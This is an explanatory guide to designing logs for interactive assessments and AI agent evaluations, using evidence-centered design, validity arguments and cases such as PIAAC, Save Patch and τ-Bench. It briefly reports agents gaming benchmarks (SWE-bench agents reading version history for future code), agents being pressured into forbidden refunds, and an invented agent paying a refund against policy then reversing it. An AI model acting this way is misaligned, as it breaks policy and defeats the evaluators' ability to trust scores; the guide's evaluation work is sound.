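# Designing logs and telemetry for interactive assessments and AI agent evaluations

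## Why the log has to be designed before the assessment runs

An interactive assessment is a test in which the test taker, a person or an AI model, acts inside a simulated environment, such as a game, a virtual laboratory or a mock customer-service desk, and those actions change what happens next. The software that runs the environment can keep a log of what happened. Each entry in the log, called a log event, records at least the name of an occurrence, its time or place in the order of events, and an identifier of who acted and in which task. Telemetry consists of log events that the running assessment sends automatically to a data store. *Log and Process Data*, part of a guide to computer-based testing, lists "stream data", "event data" and "process data" among the terms that researchers use and sometimes mix. It counts as log data both what the test taker does (clicks, typed text, mouse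 movements) and what the system does internally, such as running a timer.

Every test taker who answers a multiple-choice question sees the same words, and the answer they choose is nearly all the evidence there is to record. In an interactive task, each move changes the situation for the next one, so two people who start from the same screen may face quite different problems ten moves later. Each person's final result is one entry among hundreds in their log.

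Some of the other log entries matter more than the result. In *Games for Assessment*, Shute and Sun (2019) review a study of persistence in Physics Playground, a game that teaches physics. The researchers estimated persistence from the average time a student spent on unsolved problems and how often the student returned to them. Those measures correlated with a separate performance test of persistence. A file of final results would show these problems only as failures.

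If the software does not record an event as it happens, later analysis usually cannot recover it. A person cannot take the same test fresh a second time. An AI model can, but its behavior usually varies from run to run, so whatever was odd about the first run may not recur.

### Agents and the software around them

An agent here is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions and using tools to reach a goal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. At each step the model produces text, which often includes reasoning and usually contains a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as a web search, a shell command or a database query. The function runs, and the model receives the result, any error message and the new environment state (the current contents of the simulated world). The loop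 repeats until the agent submits something or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results.

Two layers of software surround the model. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a bare model into an agent. The harness runs the evaluation. It hosts the environment, records the run and applies the grader, the procedure that decides whether the agent succeeded. Some benchmarks include their own scaffold, which blurs the boundary between the layers. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider, so reconstructing what input the agent received can take some work.

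Most agent benchmarks then report one bit per run, pass or fail.

### One request, three runs

An invented case shows what that bit leaves out, and it will serve as the example from here on. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel booking R17 and refund 240 dollars. Airline policy allows refunds only within 24 hours of booking, and 30 hours have passed, so the agent should decline. It does so in three separate runs:

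- Run A reads the booking, reads the policy, and declines.
- Run B issues the refund at 12.0 seconds, reverses it at 52.0 seconds, and then declines.
- Run C declines without opening the booking.

If the simulated airline stores current balances but no payment history, all three runs end with the same database and the same reply to the customer. A grader that checks only how the runs end passes all three.

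An airline would not want to treat these runs alike. In Run B, the agent paid out money against policy, and the payment stood for 40 seconds. In a live system, the money might have been unrecoverable by then. In Run C, the agent gave the right answer without looking up the one fact that made it right, and an agent that refuses every refund would reach the same outcome.

A better set of tasks would catch some of this. If one task had a customer who booked ten hours ago, an agent that always refuses would fail it. But more tasks wouldn't reveal the fault in Run B, because it was over before the grader looked. To find it, the grader would need a log of what the database contained during the run. τ-Bench Airline, a real benchmark, resembles the invented case in having a simulated customer, a database and a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues found failures in its logs that did not show up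 in the scores.

They also respond to the objection that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still shown capability, and that evaluators should not prescribe the route. They answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold, the environment or the model. The objection holds if the only claim is that this customer ended up with a refund, since the three runs are then equally good, but it fails if the claim also covers the next customer. Evaluators therefore have to decide what the results are supposed to show before they can decide what belongs in the log.

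### Starting from the claim

Educational testing has a detailed method for putting the claim first, called evidence-centered design, which Robert Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg developed at Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the late 1990s. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) describe it as building an argument first and then turning it into tasks, rubrics and scores. They model the argument on reasoning in court. For example, a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one. The sighting is consistent with guilt, but a friend might have lent the defendant a different red car. Inferring the theft from the sighting requires a warrant, which is a general reason for thinking that this kind of observation supports this kind of claim. It also requires addressing the other explanations.

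The method divides the design into three models:

- The student model states what the assessment claims about the test taker. (The name has stuck, even where the "student" is a piece of software.)
- The evidence model states what behavior would support the claim, and how strongly.
- The task model describes the situations that should bring the behavior out.

Shute (2026), in *The Essence of ECD*, illustrates the three models with tennis. The student model contains forehand, backhand, serve and footwork, with footwork weighted most heavily because a good stroke depends on it. The evidence model combines evidence rules, which turn what an observer sees into scores, with a statistical model, which uses those scores to update the claims about the player. For example, a player might earn up to six points across three signs of a good forehand. Three points gives a proportion of 0.5, which falls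 in the "medium" band and changes the estimate of the player's stroke and, in turn, of their overall tennis ability. The task model includes conditions such as the court surface. Rafael Nadal won far more on clay than on grass, so a test held only on grass would underrate him.

For the airline agent, the student model might contain only the claim that the agent applies the refund rule to the facts of each booking. The task model includes requests on both sides of the 24-hour limit. A rule in the evidence model could require the agent to open both the booking and the policy before it refuses a refund or changes any balance. Whether the agent does so is a process indicator, a variable computed from the course of the work and read as a sign of how someone worked. Run A satisfies the evidence rule and the other two runs break it. An analyst can apply this rule only if the log shows the agent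 opening the booking, opening the policy and making the refund, in an order the analyst can trust.

Shute concedes that building good models for this method takes a great deal of time and expertise before anyone takes the test, and that claims become unmanageable if they are too fine-grained and yield vague evidence if they are too coarse. Open environments add to the difficulty because the designer wants structured data while the player wants freedom to explore. These problems are reasons to keep the list of claims short, but they don't make it any safer to write the list after the data have come in.

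### The inferences behind a score

Getting from a pass mark to a claim such as "this agent can handle refunds" takes several steps, and each can fail separately. A validity argument is the chain of reasons and evidence that supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. The most widely used account of its steps comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. *Validation of educational assessments* (2016), a primer for people who build simulations, describes four steps: from a performance to the score an assessor records, from the combined scores to how the person does in the test setting, from there to how they do in real life, and from that to a decision. Language testers often add a step called explanation, from consistent performance to the ability behind it.

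| Inference | The step it takes | In the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From what the agent did to a score that represents it accurately | A pass for Run B describes the ending correctly and leaves out a forbidden refund |
| Generalization | From these tasks to all the tasks the test could have contained | Booking R17 stands in for every refund request of its kind |
| Explanation | From consistent scores to the ability that produces them | The agent declines because it applies the 24-hour rule, and not because it always declines |
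| Extrapolation | From the test to the real setting | The agent behaves the same way with real customers and real payments |
| Decision | From expected performance to an action | The airline lets the agent issue refunds without supervision |

The last step covers more than accuracy. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (2025) calls this step "implications" and includes in it the consequences of a decision for learners, instructors and society.

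Logs are relevant to all five steps, but they probably add most to explanation. Without a log, collecting evidence for an explanation can require separate studies. ETS's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT Scores* (2024) describes several for its TOEFL English test. One of the propositions behind the scores is that the processes and strategies people use on the test reveal their academic English. To support it, researchers analyzed the writing of 36 examinees on prototype essay tasks in one study, and in others had test takers report aloud what they were doing as they answered reading questions. A well-designed log collects some evidence of this kind from every run, but that evidence isn't conclusive by itself. The log of Run A shows that the agent opened the policy, but the agent might still have refused out of habit. That explanation becomes hard to believe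 only when the log is considered together with the second customer, the one inside the 24 hours.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry Kane's approach over to machine-learning benchmarks and write the logic in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, the measurements M on a set of models F, together with further assumptions A, imply the inference I. Evaluators do most of their work on A. They state the inference, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that computer-vision researchers long used to measure progress. When other researchers rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but the ranking of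 the models held. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise caution about absolute error rates and defend the more modest claim about rankings.

Narrowing a claim like this requires evidence about the conditions, and in an agent evaluation much of that evidence exists only if the log records it. For example, the first condition that Freiesleben and Zezulka list for generalization is that the test data be independent of the model. With photographs, an evaluator can investigate this before the test. But an agent with a web browser can break the condition during a run by finding the answers online, and the final submission will look no different.

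Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion may fail too, even if the others hold. The scoring inference fails in Run B, and the explanation inference fails in Run C. Testing the agent on a thousand more expired bookings would not fix the explanation inference.

On this account, validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. A log, likewise, can only be judged against a particular claim. The same log may be enough to show that the agent leaves the database in the right state but useless for showing that it checks before it pays.

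### Logs kept for other purposes

Nearly all software keeps logs, but Hao and Mislevy (2018) argue in *The Evidence Trace File* against relying on them for assessment evidence. Programmers keep logs to monitor and debug software, which Hao and Mislevy regard as a fundamentally different purpose from gathering evidence about a test taker. They warn that putting both kinds of information into one file leads to confusion and "even confrontation" among designers, developers and scoring experts.

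During Run B, a payment server might log two successful requests, at 12.0 and 52.0 seconds. To an engineer, this looks like a healthy system. These are raw events, recorded as the platform produces them, with no task meaning attached. An assessor needs contextualized events, which are named for what they mean in the task, such as "issued a refund outside the 24-hour window" and then "reversed the refund". An analyst can sometimes work out contextualized events from raw ones, but here that would require the age of the booking and the text of the policy, and there is no reason for a payment server to store either.

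Hao and Mislevy propose requiring developers to deliver a separate evidence trace file with its own specification. The designers and scoring experts state in advance what the file must contain. The developers can organize their own logs however they like, as long as they can produce this file.

Even if storage is cheap enough to record everything and sort it out later, the log still has to be designed in advance, because software records only what somebody thought to have it report. In Run C, the evidence against the agent is that the log doesn't show it opening the booking. But a server set up for monitoring may record changes and errors and skip ordinary reads, in which case the event would be missing from Run A as well. Or the scaffold may have pasted the booking details into the agent's instructions, so that the agent had no need to open anything. The missing event counts against the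 agent only if the designers made sure beforehand that the software would record every opening of a booking and everything the agent received at the start.

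## Working back from a claim to the events to record

A designer can get from a claim about a test taker to a list of log events in five steps. These steps follow Goldhammer et al. (2021), who adapted evidence-centered design to the logs of large international tests.

1. State the claim, and decide whether it concerns how the test taker worked or only what they produced.
2. Name the attribute of the work process behind the claim, such as planning, effort or the checking of sources.
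3. Choose a process indicator that should rise or fall with that attribute.
4. Define the actions and process states from which an analyst will compute the indicator. An action is a meaningful act at a point in time, such as opening a page. A process state is a stretch of work with a beginning, an end and a duration, such as reading that page.
5. List the log events that mark each action and the start and end of each process state.

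The analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the events, then working out the actions and process states, computing the indicator, and only then making a claim about the person. If the designer forgot an event in step 5, the analyst lacks the data needed to begin.

The procedure can end at step 1, because some claims need no evidence about the process. *The Uses of Process Data in PISA* (2023), a paper for the governing board of the OECD's international school test, describes a scale devised by Bergner and von Davier. At one end are tasks such as adding two numbers, where the right answer is enough evidence. In the middle are tasks such as a virtual science experiment, where a student who works methodically can earn a higher score than one who finds the same answer by trial and error. At the other end are tasks designed to measure the process itself. PISA 2025, for example,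 assesses self-regulated learning, which means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own study. A scoring rule might credit a student who tests an engineering design after each substantial change.

Claims about the airline agent vary along the same scale. Checking that "the customer received the right answer" requires only the final reply, but "the agent never pays out money against policy" is entirely about what happens before that reply.

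### Job Search, from the claim to two clicks

Goldhammer et al. illustrate the steps with an item called Job Search from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. The test taker sees a simulated search engine with links to job sites and has to bookmark every site that charges no fee and requires no registration. Two sites qualify, one of which is called Great Jobs.

Suppose the claim is that a test taker puts effort where the task requires it. Goldhammer et al. call this attribute "allocation of cognitive resources" and use time spent on relevant pages as its indicator. A page is relevant if it contains information needed for the solution or if the test taker has to pass through it to get there. The process states are therefore visits to relevant pages. Each visit begins and ends with a navigation event, so the log must record every click that moves the test taker between pages.

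Goldhammer et al. print two successive entries of the kind such a log contains. At 164,959 milliseconds, the test taker clicks a text link whose target is "unit10page14". At 166,984 milliseconds, they click the home button in the toolbar. An analyst who knows the item can translate these into two actions, going from the search results to Great Jobs and going back again. Between them lies one process state, a visit to Great Jobs:

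166,984 − 164,959 = 2,025 milliseconds

The indicator is the sum or average of all such visits, so this one contributes about two seconds.

Neither entry contains the name Great Jobs, so the analyst needs the item's documentation to know which site "unit10page14" is. The entry for the home button also doesn't identify the page the test taker was leaving. Only the previous entry shows that, so if the software had lost the first click, the analyst would learn very little from the second.

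From the two clicks, the analyst can tell how long the page was open but not whether the test taker read it. Goldhammer et al. suggest testing the interpretation by changing the task. The designer could move the information about fees from a bulleted list into the middle of a paragraph, or put it one more click away. If people then spend longer on the relevant pages, that supports the interpretation. To run this test, the designer has to record which version of the task each person saw, which is easy to forget because it isn't an action by the test taker.

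The same indicator can also need different events in different tasks. To check the facts before acting, an agent might query a database in one task and open an email in another, so the designer has to repeat steps 4 and 5 for each task. It helps to write down how the events map to the indicator. *Analytics of self-regulated learning scaffolding* describes how researchers used a theory of learning to choose which data to collect, and settled on navigation clicks, mouse traces and keystrokes. An "action library" and a "process library" then mapped those data onto learning processes.

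### When the behavior leaves no trace

Step 5 sometimes fails because the behavior produces no event. Goldhammer et al. imagine a variant of Job Search with only the page of search results, where the test taker has to choose a source from the titles, excerpts and addresses shown. People would still divide their attention among these snippets, but only by moving their eyes, so extra logging could not recover how long they looked at each one. The designer would have to add an eye tracker or change the task.

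*Validating process variables of sourcing in an assessment of multiple document comprehension* (Hahnel, Kroehne and colleagues, 2019) examines sourcing, which means considering who wrote a document and for what purpose. On an ordinary page, the author's name sits next to the text, so a student can glance at it without leaving a trace. The designers of the test used in this study had moved the source to a separate page that students opened by clicking a button, so each consultation produced a timestamped event.

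The sample was 310 students at two German universities. Each student worked through three of six units, each with two or three documents and a set of questions about them. This gave 2,485 observations, each covering one student and one document. Students opened the source in 68 percent of these observations. Theories of reading suggest several reasons for opening the source, and Hahnel and colleagues defined one indicator each for three of them.

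| Indicator | Supposed reason | Evidence rule | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive sourcing | To know what to expect from the text | The student opens the source within the first 10 percent of their time on the document | 34% |
| Repeated sourcing | To refresh the memory of who claimed what | The student opens the source more than once | 34% |
| Task-related sourcing | To answer a question just read | The student goes from a question to the document and on to its source, with at most 10 seconds on the document | 21% |

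All three rules use the same click. The events around it and the time between them determine which indicator it counts toward.

Hahnel and colleagues then derived predictions from the theories and checked them with a statistical model. Its coefficients are in log odds, where zero means no relationship and a positive number means the behavior becomes more likely. Students with better scores on the comprehension test did more sourcing of all three kinds (0.41 for proactive, 0.53 for repeated and 0.27 for task-related). School-leaving grades predicted only proactive sourcing, as expected if it is a general study habit. Students returned to sources more often when a unit had three documents instead of two (1.56) and when the documents contradicted each other more (0.91), which fits the idea that they were refreshing their memory.

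Other predictions failed. Hahnel and colleagues expected more task-related sourcing in units with more questions about sources, but the coefficient of 0.20 was not statistically significant. Because the indicator is defined as sourcing in response to such questions, they advise against interpreting it until someone improves the definition. They also predicted that the order of the units would make no difference, but the odds of proactive sourcing were about five times as high in the third unit as in the first (coefficient 1.63). Students may have needed to warm up, or they may have learned during the test that sources were useful.

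The successes need some discounting too. Some comprehension questions required information about the sources, so students who opened the sources had an advantage, which could inflate the link between sourcing and test scores. The log also doesn't rule out that some students clicked early out of curiosity.

Storing each click and its time lets analysts revise an indicator that fails. Hahnel and colleagues chose the 10-second limit after looking at how long students typically spent on the document, and they suspect that it is too long. Another analyst can try five seconds with the same log, which would be impossible if the software had stored only the label "task-related".

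Adding a button also changes what the researchers measure. Hahnel and colleagues note that keeping source information separate is natural for a website with an "About us" page but artificial for a scientific paper. A reader who would have noticed the author's name in passing now has to decide to look for it. Static screens, however, leave out some of what readers do with sources. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* reports an eye-tracking study of AI chatbots that showed people static screens for 60 seconds. People looked at a source at least once in each of the 92 trials, but they couldn't click, so the researchers could not observe anyone opening a link, reading the source and coming back. The researchers recommend that future studies combine eye tracking with click logs.

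A designer faces the same decision with an agent. If the scaffold pastes the refund policy into the agent's instructions, no event will show when the agent consults it. If the agent has to fetch the policy with a tool call, the log will record the fetch, but the task will also test whether the agent looks up the policy unprompted. The better choice is probably whichever resembles the real system. A fetch also differs slightly from a person's page visit, because a person can open a page without reading it, while a fetched policy does enter the model's input. In both cases, we can only infer whether the policy influenced the decision.

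### A specification for the airline agent

In the airline example, the claim is that the agent applies the 24-hour rule to each booking, and the indicator is whether it looks up the booking and the policy before it refuses or pays. The attribute that connects them is checking before acting. The actions to record are opening the booking, opening the policy, and refusing or paying. No process state is needed here, because the indicator depends only on the order of the actions, not their duration.

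The first row of the table below records the result, and the other rows do the same for three more claims. The table has an extra column for rival explanations, meaning other ways the same events could have happened. It leaves out the identifiers and sequence position that every log event needs.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Event | Fields | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the 24-hour rule to the facts of the booking | It refuses everyone, or its instructions already contained the facts | Opened booking; opened policy; sent decision | Booking number, time of booking, policy text returned, full starting instructions | The agent opens the right booking and the policy before it refuses a refund or changes a balance |
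| The agent never pays a refund that the policy forbids | The payment tool rejected the request, so no money moved | Requested refund; completed refund; reversed refund | Booking number, age of booking, amount, result of the request, balance before and after | Any completed refund on a booking older than 24 hours is a violation, even if the agent reverses it |
| The agent keeps to the rule when a customer presses for an exception | It misread the booking and would have paid anyway | Customer asked for an exception; completed refund | Text of each message, booking details returned to the agent, amount | A forbidden refund counts if it comes after the pressure and gives the customer what they pressed for |
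| The agent pays customers who qualify | It tried to pay and the tool failed | Requested refund; received error; completed refund | Age of booking, amount requested and paid, error message | For bookings within 24 hours, the correct amount reaches the customer; analysts review tool failures separately |

Run B, in which the agent paid a refund and then reversed it, breaks the rules in the first two rows. Run C, in which the agent refused without opening the booking, breaks only the rule in the first row.

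The third row adapts a procedure that Kirgis and colleagues applied to τ-Bench Airline. They looked for runs in which the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbids and the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into a violation.

Many of the fields come from the column of rival explanations. Without it, a designer might record only that the agent requested a refund. Because the column lists the possibility that the payment tool rejected the request, the designer also records the result and the balances.

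Testing some rival explanations, such as that the agent refuses everyone, requires another task rather than another log field. To find out whether pressure caused a forbidden refund, the evaluators need a task with the same booking and a customer who asks once and accepts the answer. Such a task is much easier to add while they are filling in a table than after the runs are over.

### How much proof the purpose requires

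Two evaluators can use the same table and still need logs of different quality. Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to choose one of three "validity targets" before they begin: whether a score reflects real capability, whether that capability will carry over to practical use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The target sets the burden of proof, meaning how much error of each kind the analysis can tolerate.

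Their example of a safety target is to find the runs in which a coding agent deletes a database. Such runs are rare, and a person can check each suspected case by reading the log. A false alarm therefore takes only a few minutes to rule out, while a missed deletion defeats the purpose of the search. The evaluators should set up the search to miss as few deletions as possible, even if it raises some false alarms.

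Estimating how common something is, or how much it affects success, is different, because missed cases and false alarms both distort the answer. In the τ-Bench work, Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to flag tasks in which the benchmark, not the agent, was at fault. Their manual review found 25 such tasks out of 50. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25. Its flags would work quite well for choosing which tasks a person should read, since they missed only two faulty ones. But using them to estimate how many tasks are faulty would give 70 percent instead of 50. The manual count is also open to dispute, since a team at Amazon that reviewed the same tasks agreed with it on 41 of the 50.

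These requirements apply to both the log and its readers. To find rare forbidden refunds, the airline's evaluators need a record of every completed payment from every run, with enough context to tell whether it broke the policy. Saving a random tenth of the runs would lose about nine tenths of these refunds.

Suppose they want to know how much checking the booking helps. The agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs where it checks and in 60 of 100 where it doesn't. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behavior divided by the rate without it, is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If the software fails to record the check in half of the runs where it happened, 50 runs with 45 successes move into the wrong group. That group then has 105 successes in 150 runs, or 70 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.70, or about 1.29. The lost events remove over a third of the apparent benefit, even though the agents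 behaved the same way. Recording checks that the agent didn't make also distorts the comparison. If the scaffold opens every booking automatically and the software attributes this to the agent, runs without any real check are counted as runs with one.

Even perfect records would not show that checking caused the successes, because agents may, for example, check more often on easy bookings. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for differences between tasks and models, and advise against causal claims unless the evaluators have run an experiment or something close to one.

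### Recording everything and mining it later

All this planning invites an obvious objection. Storage is cheap, so why not record everything the software can report and look for patterns afterward?

The best argument for keeping full records is that evaluators can't specify events for behavior they haven't imagined. Kirgis and colleagues argue that as agents' tasks grow longer, even rigorous evaluators will fail to foresee every shortcut. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, some agents looked through the version history and found a future state of the code they were supposed to fix. Faults in the benchmark itself can be just as hard to anticipate. In τ-Bench Airline, they included a customer whose name differed between two records and a grader that rejected correct cancellations because of a type error. Kirgis and colleagues found these faults by examining full records of runs.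 When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

Analysts of PIAAC, a test of adults' skills, used its logs to detect fabricated interviews. In two countries, some respondents' records were identical down to the timing. A log that contained only the events needed to measure literacy might not have exposed the fabrication.

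The same logs are an example of how much can be missing when nobody chooses the events in advance. In the foreword to an OECD report on the PIAAC logs, Andreas Schleicher, the organization's director for education and skills, calls them "largely an unintended by-product" of testing by computer. He concedes that some of the information researchers want is missing and that the rest is often cumbersome to extract and harder to interpret. More storage wouldn't have supplied the missing information. It also wouldn't produce events for attention to search snippets, because the task gave people nothing to click.

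Patterns found by data mining can also be hard to interpret. Researchers applied a decision tree, a method that sorts people by a series of simple splits, to German field-test logs of Job Search. People who visited at least eight sites and bookmarked exactly two had the best chance of success, and the tree classified 96.7 percent of respondents correctly. That accuracy is impressive, but the pattern explains little about why people succeeded. The correct answer consists of two bookmarks, so half of the pattern nearly restates it. Visiting eight sites might reflect careful comparison or a habit of clicking on everything, and the tree can't distinguish the two.

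According to Goldhammer et al., if an algorithm sorts people into clusters, researchers need a theory to explain what the members of a cluster have in common. If it learns to predict an outcome, they need separate evidence that the outcome is valid, and they must test the resulting rule on data they did not use to build it. This test is more important when the algorithm searches thousands of possible features, because some will match the outcome by chance.

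Studies of action sequences in large-scale assessments rarely rest on a theory of how people work through the tasks, and most of those on complex problem-solving are exploratory. Most research on digital writing, by contrast, draws on models of how writers plan, draft and revise. *Potential benefits and challenges of log data in large-scale assessment* (Goldhammer, 2023) lists the lack of theory connecting recorded actions to attributes of the work process as one of the field's open problems.

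The scarcity of theory counts against designed logging too, because a designer can't derive good indicators from a theory that doesn't exist. Even with theories to work from, Hahnel and colleagues advise against interpreting one of their three indicators. But designed logging made that failure visible, because they had written down what task-related sourcing should predict and could see that it didn't. Researchers who name a cluster after looking at the data have no such prediction to test unless they make one and collect new data.

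Goldhammer et al. conclude that the field needs exploration as well as theory. Provasnik (2019) similarly says in *Closing Remarks*, from a conference on process data, that a feedback loop between design and analysis is essential, but warns against generalizing from one item to all items. Provasnik also finds it unclear how large-scale assessment systems could change to accommodate such a loop.

Evaluators of agents are in a better position, since they can often change the harness and run the same tasks again within days. They can treat the events in the specification table as guaranteed, and check before the evaluation that each one is logged. They can also keep the complete messages, tool calls and results, in case agents behave in ways nobody foresaw. When someone notices a new shortcut in this broader record, the evaluators add a row to the table, with its own rival explanations and evidence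 rule, and test the rule on new runs, because the runs that led to it can't also confirm it.

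## Choosing the level of detail and context of each event

The specification table for the airline agent lists events such as "opened booking", but software doesn't log an event under that name unless somebody programs it to. By default, it logs function calls or button clicks. For each row of the table, the designer has to decide how small an event to log and how much context to log with it.

### Why a click has no fixed meaning

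*Log and Process Data* explains that two programs can present identical test content and still produce different raw events, because each platform's software determines which events it captures and how. For example, one program might log a mouse press and a mouse release where another logs a single click. An indicator that counts raw events could therefore double when a test moves to new software, even if people behave the same way. The guide recommends computing indicators from actions and process states instead. Each platform then needs its own translation from raw events into actions, but the definition of the indicator stays the same.

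Agent evaluations have the same problem. An agent might open booking R17 by calling a function named get_booking in one scaffold, writing a database query in another, and clicking through the airline's website in a third. An indicator that counts calls to get_booking would be zero in the second and third scaffolds. To compare the three, evaluators have to translate each raw event into the action "opened booking R17".

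Even on one platform, the same raw event can mean different things at different points in a task. *Log and Process Data* divides the work on a task into states, each defined by what is on the screen and what the test taker can do there. For example, a click on option C is a first answer if the test taker hasn't answered the question yet, but a changed answer if option A is already selected.

Sometimes an event's meaning depends on what happens later. While a question is still open, nobody can tell whether a click is the test taker's final answer, so an analyst must wait until the question closes to separate the time spent responding from the time afterward. Similarly, the refund issued at 12.0 seconds in Run B was reversed 40 seconds later. An analyst can label it a "temporary refund" from the finished log, but software that names events as they occur would have to label it before the reversal.

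A task's author can program the software to produce contextualized events during the test, or an analyst can derive them from raw events later. *Log and Process Data* recommends having the software produce them when deriving them would be laborious or when the design has already defined them. The software should still keep the raw events so that analysts can revise a faulty rule, as with the 10-second limit for task-related sourcing.

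### Good and bad records in Save Patch

*A Primer on Data Logging to Support Extraction of Meaningful Information* (Chung and Kerr, 2012) gives the best-known guidelines for writing such events. Its examples come from Save Patch, a game about fractions. The player helps a character called Patch bounce home across a grid by placing trampolines and loading them with coils. Two coils of 1/3 make Patch bounce 2/3 of a unit. Red lines on the grid mark whole units, and green dots divide each unit into equal parts.

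Chung and Kerr recommend deciding in advance which behavior to log and writing it in a structured format. Their other recommendations concern the content of each event:

- Log behavior that maps directly onto the knowledge, skills or attitudes that the game targets.
- Record the behavior itself, not an inference about it.
- Include enough information to make the event unambiguous at the grain the analysis needs. (The grain is the size of the smallest thing that gets its own record.)
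- Capture enough context to link the event to what this player was experiencing in the game.

*Identifying Key Features of Student Performance in Educational Video Games and Simulations* (Kerr and Chung, 2012), a study of the game by the same two researchers, includes a sample log in which a student builds up 3/3 on a trampoline by adding three coils of 1/3. The first row below records the second coil. The other two are invented examples of how a programmer might have recorded the same moment badly.

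| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Student 1115; 3062.913 seconds; code 3010, added fraction; position 1/0; added 1/3; result 2/3 | Reconstruct the move and compare it with what the level required |
| Student 1115; 3062.913 seconds; mouse released at x = 412, y = 233 | Very little without the exact screen layout and the position of every object at that moment |
| Student 1115; 3062.913 seconds; understands thirds | Accept the programmer's judgment or ignore it, since the move behind it is missing |

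The good record provides context by including the running total of 2/3. Without it, the analyst would have to add up every earlier coil on that trampoline, and the total would be wrong if any were missing from the log. The record would be better if it also included the game level, which has no column in the sample. Kerr and Chung point out that adding a fourth means something different in a level divided into fourths than in a level divided into thirds. They had to separate the data by level before they could analyze it.

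Each record also describes its event at two levels of detail. The code 3010 covers every addition of a fraction, and the remaining columns give the details of this one. An analyst can count the rows with code 4010 to find out how often a student restarted a level, or read the detail columns to study which fractions the student chose.

Kerr and Chung aimed for "the smallest usable grain size", and they did not count every click as usable. Their game logged only clicks that did something, such as selecting a coil or pressing the reset button. They regarded clicks on the background as noise, which is reasonable if the claims are about fractions. But a student who clicked on the background for 20 seconds because the controls made no sense would look the same in this log as a student who had paused to think.

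### Why the log should describe and not diagnose

The results from Save Patch are a good argument for the rule against recording inferences. Kerr and Chung analyzed about 40 minutes of play from each of 155 students in grades six to eight. They used cluster analysis to group actions that tended to occur in the same attempts at a level. Experts had predicted that students would struggle to add fractions with different denominators, but that error made up only 5 percent of the errors the analysis identified.

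The most common mistake, which made up 47 percent of errors, was finding the denominator by counting the dots inside a unit instead of the spaces between them. Two dots divide a unit into thirds, but these students thought they were working with halves. Kerr and Chung had not expected this error to matter much. Another 19 percent of errors came from students who avoided the mathematics and placed the coils in the order the game listed them.

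If the programmers had built the experts' predictions into the game, logging each failed attempt only as "addition error" or "other error", nearly all of the attempts would have been logged as "other error". Nobody could have told those errors apart later. Kerr and Chung could find the unexpected errors because the log contained the size and position of each coil.

The error labels are inferences too. If a level calls for 3/3 and a student adds three coils of 1/2, the student may have miscounted the dots or guessed. Another researcher can still dispute the interpretation, because the record of what the student did doesn't depend on it.

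The boundary between describing and inferring is not always sharp. For example, "Issued a refund outside the 24-hour window" goes slightly beyond description because it applies a rule to facts. A practical test is whether someone who knows the task, but has no opinion about the agent, could check the statement against other fields in the log. They could check the refund statement if the log also included the age of the booking and the amount paid, but they couldn't check "Tried to please the customer" this way.

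### How ADAGE attaches context

A research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted a scheme that would work for many games, rather than for a single game such as Save Patch. The group's early paper *Game-Based Assessment* (Halverson, Owen et al., 2012) argues that a stream of clicks is usually "too rich, and too disconnected from the game-flow" to support inferences about learning. It proposes choosing what the game collects by using a "semantic template", a set of hypotheses about which clicks are signs of learning.

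*Capturing In-Game Learner Trajectories with ADAGE (Assessment Data Aggregator for Game Environments)* (Owen, 2014) describes the group's later framework, ADAGE, which builds these choices into the structure of every event. Designers first identify the parts of the game where evidence should appear. These can be the repeated units through which a player progresses, such as quests; moments that directly test the subject matter; and a final level that combines the skills learned earlier. At each of these points, the game logs what the player did and how the game responded. It also attaches what Owen calls the Virtual Context, which can include the time, the level and the position on the screen.

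One of the games is Progenitor X, in which players grow stem cells to treat people infected by a zombie virus. In a sample event, a player uses the "Move Tool" at coordinates (39.0, 43.5) during a "Cell Cycle". The label "Cell Cycle" identifies the kind of puzzle the player was working on, which an analyst could not tell from the coordinates alone.

Owen compared the logs of 110 middle-school students with their improvement on a biology test and found no relationship between total failures and learning. But the log also showed how and where each failure happened, so Owen could separate students who set up a puzzle correctly and then let the cells die from students who chose the wrong cells. The type of puzzle also mattered. In the game's fifth objective, the students who improved least failed the tissue puzzle about twice as often as those who improved most. Without this context, a researcher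 with a log that recorded only "failed" would have concluded that failure was unrelated to learning.

The log allowed Owen to ask a better question about failure, but the result should be tested again on new players. Owen computed 194 variables from one sample of students, so the analysis needs repeating even though it corrected for multiple comparisons. In the seventh objective, failures on the tissue puzzle had no relationship to learning.

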